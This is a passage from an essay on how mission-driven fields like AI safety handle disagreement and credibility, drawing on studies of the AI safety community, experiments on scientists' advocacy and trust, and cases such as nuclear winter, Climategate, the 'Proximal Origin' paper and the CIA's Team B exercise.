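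The model therefore gives a mission-driven field some reason to tolerate people who stick to unfashionable methods, but much less reason to tolerate stubbornness about the premise everyone shares. Funders could also preserve variety, without anyone having to reason badly, by reserving some money for unpopular approaches and for researchers who doubt the premise.

### Studies of the AI safety community

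Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", which sustains itself because its recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same movement, take a job at an AI company and then publish on the forums that first interested her.

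*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, uses this study to warn that a community so reliant on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture. The risk is plausible, but the study did not examine other communities in depth. Particle physicists also have their own jargon, close networks and shared ways of recruiting students. A description of how beliefs spread in AI safety can't show whether those beliefs are wrong, or whether people in the field hold them more rigidly than people in other fields hold theirs.

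Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased algorithms. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that the most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields.

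Most of the dependence on a few people in the second figure comes from the general shape of the network, in which some authors have many more collaborators than others. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, the top 1% still lay on 53% of the paths. Other results show a real but moderate separation between the fields. About 17% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were linked within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields.

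Co-authorship is also a poor measure of openness, because specialists in most subjects write mainly with each other, and people can read and answer critics without writing papers with them. The dataset leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the AI safety debate takes place. A divide between two fields can't show which one is closed, or whether a sense of mission is responsible, since ethics researchers have a mission too.

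### Disagreement inside the field

McLean's interviews give more direct evidence of what people in AI safety think of their own field. He interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them for their seniority, variety of views and ease of access. Eight said that the field was too insular, nine that it relied too much on abstract arguments, and four that people deferred too readily to a few leading thinkers. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, said of the AI safety community's record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

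The experts also disagreed with one another. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard account, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two rejected it. Some thought the field's public warnings were too extreme, while Krueger thought researchers were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over.

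McLean's interviewees disagreed about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and what to do about it, more than people merely repeating a creed would. But all of them already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could cause one, and nobody from MIRI was available. McLean also did not ask everyone about every topic, so the nine who didn't call the field insular may not have disagreed with those who did.

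Self-criticism shows openness only if people act on it. The field did change its methods. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows work on foundations and strategy falling from 67% of recorded events before 2014 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety research grows to about 60%. The 67% is based on only nine events, but the direction of the change matches what McLean heard in interviews. Criticism of abstract theory doesn't fully explain the shift. Evan Hubinger, whom McLean also interviewed, defended the early theoretical work because researchers then had no capable AI systems to experiment on. He thought experiments became the best research to do once such systems appeared. That would have been a sensible reason to change methods even if the critics had persuaded no one.

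Nobody has a comparable record of how often people in the field have changed their minds about the premise, and those who change their minds may leave the field. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told McLean that AI safety people had convinced themselves that the best way to save the world was to do the technical work they already enjoyed. Such a bias would lead those who stay to overrate how much their own approach could help, even if they were right about the danger.

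### Groups that went badly wrong

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, 2025) describes much worse cases from the rationalist community, a movement that grew partly around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong. Brennan, who belongs to the community, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups that developed very strange beliefs. The most notorious, the Zizians, have been linked to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, began as an independent research organization, but some of its members became preoccupied with demons. Brennan connects such groups partly to the community's promise that people who learn to think well can help shape humanity's future, and partly to members' isolation from anyone who might have told them they were going wrong.

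These cases show how far a small group can drift when its members believe that everything depends on them and have few outside ties. Brennan chose groups that had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often this happens. Most people in AI safety don't live in groups like these. Roytburg and Miller's dataset contains more than 9,600 authors whose papers concern only safety, and many of them probably have no connection to the rationalist community. Isolated groups with domineering leaders also form around religion, politics and therapy.

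### Staying at an AI company or leaving

People who agree that AI could end civilization have drawn opposite conclusions about where to work. Daniel Filan, another of McLean's interviewees, described an inside game and an outside game. In the first, people join AI companies to make them more careful. In the second, they put pressure on the companies from outside, as environmentalists do with oil companies. He thought people in AI safety mostly played the inside game, and found it hard to say which works better. Worries about safety had helped motivate the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Filan remarked that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

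One such disagreement became public in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. He had helped lead its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Leike soon joined Anthropic, another frontier company, to continue similar research.

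A belief in high stakes can't settle whether a researcher should stay at an AI company or leave. Suppose two colleagues both fear extinction. One thinks her work there lowers the risk by one in a million, while the other thinks his work raises it by the same amount, because it helps the company move faster and look responsible. With eight billion people alive, each believes 8,000 lives in expectation depend on the choice, so she stays and he resigns. If a billion more people were at risk, both would feel more strongly about their decisions, but neither would have a reason to change them.

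The main question is whether people inside a company can change what it does. Roy Woodruff's experience at Livermore partly supports both sides. He couldn't get Teller's claims about the X-ray laser corrected from inside, but he knew what needed correcting because he worked there. People who leave an AI company also lose access to its newest systems, and some contracts limit what former employees may say about the company, sometimes for life.

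Selection also changes the company when people leave. If the most worried employees go, those who remain will be more relaxed on average, and managers will hear fewer objections. However, someone who leaves can join the independent critics that Gleave thought the field needed.

An employee who stays keeps an interesting job and perhaps valuable shares, so she should be suspicious of how easily she can justify staying. Someone who gives these up to leave probably believes what he says, but he may still be wrong. Charles Laughead also lost his job over his belief in the flood, which never came.

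AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to minimise it. By warning that future AI could be catastrophic, a company also signals to investors that the technology will be powerful, and supports the argument that a responsible company should build it first. Transformer calls this a form of "safety-washing". But evidence of a specific fault can alarm customers and regulators. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff had searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former OpenAI researcher said the standard of proof was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks.

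These accounts come from a few unnamed people, and practices may have changed since they left. If the accounts are right, a listener can't correct for a company's bias by discounting all its warnings equally, because statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. An admission that a product already on sale behaves dangerously is likely to cost a company money, while a general warning about future systems may help it. For safety nonprofits, whose donors mostly fear a catastrophe, the finding against their interest would be that the danger is smaller than expected.

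## Whether talk of catastrophe costs scientists trust

A researcher can forecast well and answer her critics fairly but still fail to persuade people who take her for a campaigner. Many scientists fear this. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes fears that the public may stop believing a scientist who takes a side and that her colleagues may doubt she can still be objective. Experiments have mostly tested the effect on public trust.

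### Experiments on advocacy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post. In the mildest version, he reported a recent finding about carbon dioxide. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without saying which, or called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. Eos describes that loss as slight.

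The experiment tested mild advocacy. A Facebook post is easy to ignore, and participants rated all six versions as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whatever he posted. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to treat the result as permission to say anything they liked.

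Staying neutral may also protect scientists less than they hope. In an experiment described in *Controversy matters*, people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when he only reported recent findings, though they thought so more strongly when he recommended a solution. If listeners assume a motive anyway, much of their trust depends on whether they share it. Nuclear power divides people who agree about the climate, which may be why it was the only proposal that hurt Wilson's credibility.

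Taking sides in an election damages trust much more. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who read this rated the journal's knowledge 0.85 standard deviations lower than those who didn't. About 23% of them asked to see its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, compared with 37% of Trump supporters who weren't told. Their trust in American scientists was also about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement changed almost nobody's opinion of either candidate.

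Trust fell most among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone. We would expect this pattern if they were learning something new about the journal, which suggests that the drop was more than brief irritation.

In a milder case, advocacy slightly raised a scientist's credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants, which cools cities. In the neutral version he gave only the facts. In the other he told readers to get rid of their tiles, said he had removed his own, and asked the government to help pay. Half the readers of each version also saw a bar chart, and half saw a photograph. Credibility averaged between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly.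 The advocate scored significantly higher only when van Sebille and colleagues combined the chart and photograph groups for each text.

The advocate's largest gain was in how sensitive he seemed, and he didn't make readers more inclined to change their gardens. Readers who worried little about climate change found him slightly less credible than the neutral professor, while those who worried a lot found him slightly more credible. His text was also more personal, and a story about his own garden might have made him likeable without any advocacy. Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, so the result may not apply to warnings about the end of civilization.

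The strongest evidence that scientists can lose trust comes from *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and interviews. They rated the activist's competence only 0.15 standard deviations lower and agreed with both scientists about equally. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking a railway with one who taught classes and organized lectures. They rated the activist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower, and their confidence in the activist's findings fell from 8.2 to 6.7 out of 10. They also trusted other scientists in the activist's field a little less.

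Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had tested reactions to protest among 2,856 Americans. Scientists who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling seemed no less credible than scientists who only endorsed it. The two results are compatible because, as Thürmer and colleagues point out, the earlier experiment did not include a scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest, and most of the loss in credibility may come from taking a side in either way.

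Thürmer's second experiment also comes closest to testing the effect of talk of catastrophe. The arrested scientist was urging people to take drastic action to avoid the worst consequences of climate change, while the other calmly answered students' questions with evidence. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the arrest from that of the warning. Each participant also saw both scientists, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be for someone who heard from only one.

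Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* and concluded that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the kind of advocacy and the political setting. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens credibility, and most of the effects that studies did find were modest. People in most of the 68 countries surveyed by Cologna and colleagues wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking, so scientists who stay silent purely to protect their credibility may often be giving up influence for little benefit.

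### Claims of one's own importance

These experiments varied what scientists recommended or did, but none varied how important the scientists thought themselves. A climate scientist can campaign for a carbon tax while believing that her own research will change nothing, and another can avoid all politics yet tell an interviewer that humanity's future depends on his laboratory. Critics of grandiosity object to the second scientist, and the advocacy experiments provide very little evidence about him. *Narratives of hope and concern* similarly notes that most studies have looked at advocacy, and that less is known about what happens when climate scientists share their personal views and feelings.

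The nearest evidence concerns arrogance. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) had 317 Americans read about a fictional researcher who was developing treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague described her as not afraid to assert what she knew. In another, the colleague described her as not afraid to admit when she didn't yet know something. A third version included neither remark. Readers rated her trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when she was described as assertive, 6.4 when she was described as humble and 6.2 when she was described as neither. The last two ratings were not significantly different, so readers may have assumed that a scientist is humble until they heard otherwise.

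Koetke and colleagues found a similar gap for a psychologist, and then for a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants. When the article described the climate scientist as humble, 36% of readers asked for information about changing their diet, compared with 21% when it described her as arrogant.

Intellectual humility means knowing that one's beliefs may be wrong, which is different from having a modest view of one's role. A virologist who says she is only 20% sure her vaccine will work, but that it will save civilization if it does, is humble about her knowledge and still makes an enormous claim about her work. Listeners might admire her candour or find her absurd, and none of these experiments shows which.

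An easy way to test this would be to give participants different descriptions of the same scientist, with the same evidence and probabilities. The first would say only that a pandemic could kill billions of people, the second would add that research in her field could prevent it, and the third would add that her own project probably would. If credibility dropped only in the third, researchers could warn about the danger without losing credibility, as long as they didn't claim that their own work would probably prevent it. The experiment should include other scientists as well as the public, since colleagues decide whose papers to publish and may be quicker to notice an inflated claim.

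*Preregistration* (2026) describes a plan for a much larger trial, which will compare twenty ways of raising Americans' trust in climate scientists, chosen from 105 proposals. They include articles about peer review and about the accuracy of old climate models, conversations with chatbots, and an interview in which van Sebille talks about the harm that climate change does and how much he cares about preventing it. The researchers will question people again about a week after the five most effective treatments, which few earlier experiments did. The interview may show whether a sense of mission makes a scientist more credible, but it won't test how people respond to a scientist who claims to be the person who will avert the danger.

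Whether scientists live by their own warnings also affects how much people trust them. Van Sebille and colleagues describe experiments in which people trusted a climate scientist much less after reading that he used a lot of energy at home. Someone who says a technology could end civilization and then takes a job building it may look similarly inconsistent, even if she has good reasons.

### Honest and effective

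Koetke's last experiment exposed a problem with advising scientists to be humble. The researchers had 679 Americans read an interview with a psychologist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. Readers' belief in her results fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of 7 when she described the limitations of those results, but stayed about the same when she showed humility about herself, for instance by updating her beliefs or sharing credit with others.

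Koetke and colleagues say that admitting the limitations backfired. But people ought to believe a study less after hearing that it has serious limitations, and a scientist who keeps quiet about them gains credibility that the research doesn't deserve.

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described why scientists are tempted to play down their doubts. He said that they must tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats, but that as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a double ethical bind that no formula could resolve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means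 being both."

Critics have quoted this for decades as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate, often leaving out the last sentence. In 1996 Julian Simon, who had won the bet with Ehrlich, published a version that omitted it and added an opening about stretching the truth that Schneider never said. Schneider was describing a conflict between honesty and effectiveness, and he hoped that scientists would avoid sacrificing honesty. But critics had some reason to object, because he said that scientists "have to" play down their doubts to get attention, and a "balance" between the two sounds as if scientists might give up some honesty.

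His later advice was better. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and he thought that scientists who give short interviews should also write longer articles and books that include the caveats. This works only if the interviews and the longer works present the danger as equally likely. A scientist can simplify a 10% estimate by leaving out the details, but presenting it as a near certainty deceives the audience, even if the correct figure is in a book.

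### Nuclear winter

By then, Schneider had already been on the critics' side of a dispute over a scary scenario. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* on what would happen to the climate after a nuclear war. They argued that soot from burning cities would block sunlight, and calculated that after a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. They called this *nuclear winter*.

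Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before the paper appeared in the journal. The work had already received some criticism from about a hundred scientists at a private meeting that spring. But the magazine article left out most of the technical paper's long discussion of its uncertainties. Sagan also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the number of warheads that could set off a nuclear winter.

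The first calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which stay warm for months and would heat the land nearby. Schneider and Starley Thompson used a three-dimensional model that included these effects and found much less cooling, closer to autumn than winter. In 1986 they wrote that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They still expected severe damage to farming and thought people in countries far from the fighting could starve. The five scientists who made the first calculation also reduced their estimates in 1990.

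In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan warned on television that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer replied that rain would wash the smoke out within days. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon near the fires and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, where it could have stayed for years, and Asian harvests were safe. Singer was closer to the truth, though he had underestimated how high the smoke would go. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes and wrote that he had not stressed the uncertainty enough.

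This failed prediction was weak evidence against the whole theory of nuclear winter, because oil wells scattered over a desert burn differently from a city. The fires did test one step of the theory, in which sunlight heats black smoke and lifts it into the stratosphere, and the smoke was not lifted that way. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia was in 2017, when it rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months.

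Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would put too little soot into the stratosphere to do much harm to the climate. Toon and others replied that the group had assumed too little fuel. In a 2025 report requested by Congress, the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage, especially in how much would burn and how much soot would rise. They called for more research but treated a global effect on climate and food as a serious possibility. Sagan was therefore right to raise the alarm, though he should have sounded less sure of the details.

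No survey measured how the Kuwait forecast affected public trust in Carl Sagan. The evidence from his peers is mixed. Members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him in 1992, which his supporters blamed on resentment of his fame. Two years later, the academy gave him its highest award for using science for the public good.

### The climate emails of 2009

In November 2009, someone posted online more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In a 1999 email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, told colleagues that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many readers took this to mean that temperatures were falling and scientists were covering it up.

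The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. Scientists estimate the temperatures of past centuries partly from tree growth, but after about 1960 some northern trees suggested cooling while thermometers showed warming. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones dropped the tree-ring data after 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings. Specialists knew about the problem because members of his unit had published papers on it, but someone looking at the cover could not have known. The mismatch matters because if trees failed to record warmth after 1960, they might also have failed to record it in the Middle Ages.

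Several inquiries in Britain and the United States found no evidence that the scientists had fabricated data. The most thorough, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in 2010 that their honesty and rigour as scientists were not in doubt. His team downloaded public temperature data, wrote their own program and reproduced the warming trend within two days. Jones had also written that he would keep two papers he disliked out of an IPCC report, but the report cited both.

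Russell nevertheless called the 1999 graph misleading, because it came without an explanation of what Jones had done, and criticized a consistent failure to be open. Jones and his colleagues had resisted requests for data from critics they considered hostile. Just after one request under Britain's freedom of information law, Jones had asked colleagues to delete emails about an IPCC report. His irritation is understandable, since the critics had sent many requests, some plainly meant to be a nuisance, but it doesn't excuse asking for emails to be deleted.

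Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale and George Mason University surveyed Americans before and after the Climategate emails appeared. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from 83% in 2008 to 74% in January 2010, and the share who thought the world was warming fell from 71% to 57%. Most of the drop in belief in warming can't have come from the emails, because only about three in ten people had heard of them. The United States was also in a deep recession and having a cold winter. About half of those who had followed the story said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Those who lost trust were mostly conservatives and people with strongly individualist values. By June, the share who believed in warming had begun to recover.

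The emails reduced trust in climate scientists most among people already inclined to doubt them, who were also the people the scientists most needed to persuade. An honest caption on the 1999 graph would have prevented part of this loss.

### "Proximal Origin"

Scientists can also conceal doubts to reassure people. On 17 March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four other specialists in viruses and their evolution published *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* in *Nature Medicine*. They argued that nobody had deliberately engineered the virus that causes COVID-19, and added that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Journalists and officials cited the paper for more than a year as proof that the virus had a natural origin.

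In July 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives released the authors' private messages. In early February 2020 Andersen had written that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely", because scientists in Wuhan were already doing that kind of work. Another author, Andrew Rambaut, mentioned the uproar that would follow if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that, since they couldn't distinguish a natural virus from an escaped one, they should be content to ascribe it to natural processes. On 8 February, Andersen told a colleague that the evidence did not justify high confidence in any of the main theories.

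Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told the committee that they had changed their minds because of new evidence, as scientists should. For example, the part of the virus that grips human cells had looked designed until they learned that a coronavirus found in pangolins had nearly the same part, so evolution could produce it. They denied that Anthony Fauci, the senior US health official who had joined an early call about the question, had told them what to conclude. Their paper also said that the other theories could not yet be proved or disproved, and that new data could change the balance of evidence.

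This is a good answer to anyone who compares only the February messages with the March paper, but it is less convincing about April. A month after publication, Andersen wrote to his co-authors that he was still not fully convinced that no laboratory culture had been involved, and that they could not fully rule out engineering. He wasn't flatly contradicting himself, since someone can consider a possibility implausible without being able to rule it out. But a reader of the paper would have thought the authors much more confident than that message suggests. "We think a natural origin is more likely, but we can't exclude a laboratory accident" would have been accurate and would have held up better.

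Official bodies still disagree about where the virus came from. In June 2025 an expert group advising the WHO said that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but that it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information. US intelligence agencies are divided, and most of their judgements are held with low confidence. The CIA shifted towards a laboratory origin in January 2025. If the virus did come from animals, the paper was right about the main question but still overstated how much its authors knew.

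Nobody has isolated the paper's effect on trust. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Arguments over masks, school closures and vaccine mandates probably contributed far more to the fall than the messages, which became public only three months before the later survey.

### Advocacy, missed forecasts and concealed doubt

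Sagan's Kuwait forecast is one of many predictions of catastrophe. In *Apocalypse now?*, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970, including some by Ehrlich. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Forecasts made before 2000 and those made afterwards both typically put disaster about twenty years away.

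Counting failed forecasts of apocalypse can't show that the danger is small, because nobody would be left to count one that came true. Rode and Fischbeck worry that audiences may stop listening after enough false alarms. They didn't measure this, but in 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if people there had begun to ignore warnings.

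A forecaster loses less trust when a disaster doesn't happen if she gave a probability than if she flatly predicted it. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a scientist is reliable. The disasters she flatly predicts happen 90% of the time if she is reliable and 30% of the time if she isn't. After one miss, the probability that she is reliable and wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that she is unreliable and wrong is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the listener's confidence in her should fall to 36%. Now suppose she gives the disaster a 30% chance, and the true chance is 30% if she is reliable and 10% if she isn't. If the disaster doesn't happen, his confidence should fall only to 76%.

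In a 2015 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Those who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference.

Concealed doubt is harder to study, because it doesn't reduce trust in a scientist until somebody discovers it. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2022 experiment with about 330 British adults. Some read a confident announcement about a new COVID-19 vaccine, while others read one that admitted uncertainty. All then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had suggested. Those who read the confident version lost more trust.

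No study has compared how policy advocacy, missed forecasts and concealed doubt affect the same audience's trust in scientists, so any ranking is partly a guess. Ordinary policy advocacy seems to reduce trust least, although an election endorsement or an arrest can reduce it a good deal. A missed forecast probably reduces trust more if the scientist was certain and gave a date. Concealed doubt may well reduce it most once people find out, because it affects how they hear everything else the scientist says. Listeners can learn to treat a forecaster's 90% as 60% if she is often wrong, but if they discover that she said 90% while privately believing 50%, they no longer know how to interpret any of her numbers.

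Trust lost by overstating confidence may also be the hardest to repair. In a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues, people judged a job applicant who had been responsible for an incorrect tax return. An apology restored trust well if the applicant hadn't known the rules, but poorly if the error was deliberate. Sagan could say he had been wrong about the smoke, whereas a scientist who overstated her confidence has to admit that she knew better at the time.

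In the short run, however, the public rewards the bad habit of leaving out uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty more often than other forecasters, and that forecasts mentioning it were less visible online. A researcher who says a predicted date may well be wrong will reach fewer people now, but will have less to explain if the date passes without a catastrophe.

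## Red teams and outside review

A scientist may leave out doubts about her own work, so some organizations appoint a red team to raise them before relying on an estimate or argument. The team might test the strength of the evidence, list unstated assumptions, or describe ways the plan could fail. If an engineer put a dam's chance of collapse at 3%, a red team would ask which other dams she had compared it with, and what would have to be true for the real figure to be 0.2% or 20%.

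In computer security, a red team tries to break into a system, and at AI companies, a red team tries to make a model misbehave. They can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it. A critic of an estimate can only offer another argument, which may be worse than the original, so someone has to judge the criticism too.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

The easiest red team to arrange is a colleague who agrees to play devil's advocate. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of experiments on this practice. Typically, some participants received an expert's recommendation on a problem, such as a business decision, while others also received a critique of it. Those who saw the critique made better decisions. Dialectical inquiry, a related method in which participants received a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, showed no clear advantage over the recommendation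 alone. Valacich and Schwenk later gave a more favourable summary in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that both methods improve group performance.

Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, whereas the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared an assigned critic with someone who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants learned that two other people also favoured a low award, while a third argued for a high one. Some believed this was the third person's real opinion, and others knew the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical because the experimenters had written them all in advance. Participants who faced an assigned critic mostly thought of further reasons for their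 original view.

Participants may have assumed that the devil's advocate was holding back a better argument for the participants' own side. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore varied what people knew about the advocate's real opinion. People knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know her opinion. The researchers then measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter was more useful than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed the assigned position.

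In a 2002 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all the members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others they disagreed. The researchers also asked some groups to use a devil's advocate. Groups tended to request information that supported the option they already preferred, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

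These results are compatible with Schwenk's. An assigned critic is better than none, and a real dissenter is better than an assigned one. But encouraging colleagues to disagree doesn't reliably improve their work. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined studies of working teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse, with a correlation of about −0.2, though this may be because failing teams argue more. A larger review in 2012 found almost no overall relationship. The experiments also lasted hours at most, and their participants had not built careers on the view being criticized.

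### Team B

In 1976 the US government tried a red team of real dissenters. The president had a board of outside advisers on intelligence, including Edward Teller, who believed that the CIA and other agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. They had some reason to think so. In 1964 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. The agencies had also made the opposite mistake. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 by mid-1961, and it had four.

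George Bush, then director of the CIA, let three teams of outside experts study the secret evidence and write their own estimates. Two teams considered technical questions about missile accuracy and air defences. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and considered what the Soviet Union wanted. It concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly and win a war at any level.

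Later evidence mostly contradicted Team B. Garthoff concludes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also predicted a mobile anti-missile system that the Soviet Union never deployed. It denied that a weak economy was holding back the Soviet military, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and would keep it slow for nine years. Garthoff was not a neutral judge, because he had helped negotiate arms-control agreements that hardliners distrusted, but readers can check the bomber figures independently.

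Team B also considered it ominous that American intelligence had found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the method existed, and that spies would have found signs of it half the time if it did and never if it didn't. Finding nothing should have lowered the chance to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If secrecy made the signs harder to find, their absence would be weaker evidence against the method, but it still wouldn't be evidence for it.

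In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside review but criticized how the government had organized this one. It thought the choice of members had predetermined Team B's conclusion, because they all came from one side of the debate. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous experts. The technical teams did better, with give and take on both sides. Somebody then leaked Team B's conclusions to the press, which reported them in a garbled and one-sided form.

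Two senators defended Team B in the same report. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that anyone who wanted to know why past estimates had been too low would naturally choose people who disagreed with those estimates. He proposed judging each side by how well it predicted and explained events. Team B looked good to him by that standard in 1978, but its forecasts for the following decade failed. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the quality of the two estimates without asking which was right. His objection was fair, since a one-sided team can be correct, but nobody could yet settle the question in 1978.

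Team B did identify a real weakness. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a declassified review, supports much of the team's criticism, including that analysts had made too little effort to understand how Soviet leaders thought. But it calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". Readers could have used the criticism without accepting the team's own estimate, since people who are good at finding faults in a forecast are not necessarily better forecasters.

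### The Himalayan glaciers

The UN climate panel (IPCC) published a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 even though reviewers had questioned it, so a red team might not have prevented the error. The error became public in early 2010, a few months after the climate emails were leaked. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's twelve-member committee included climate scientists, an economist and people from unrelated fields.

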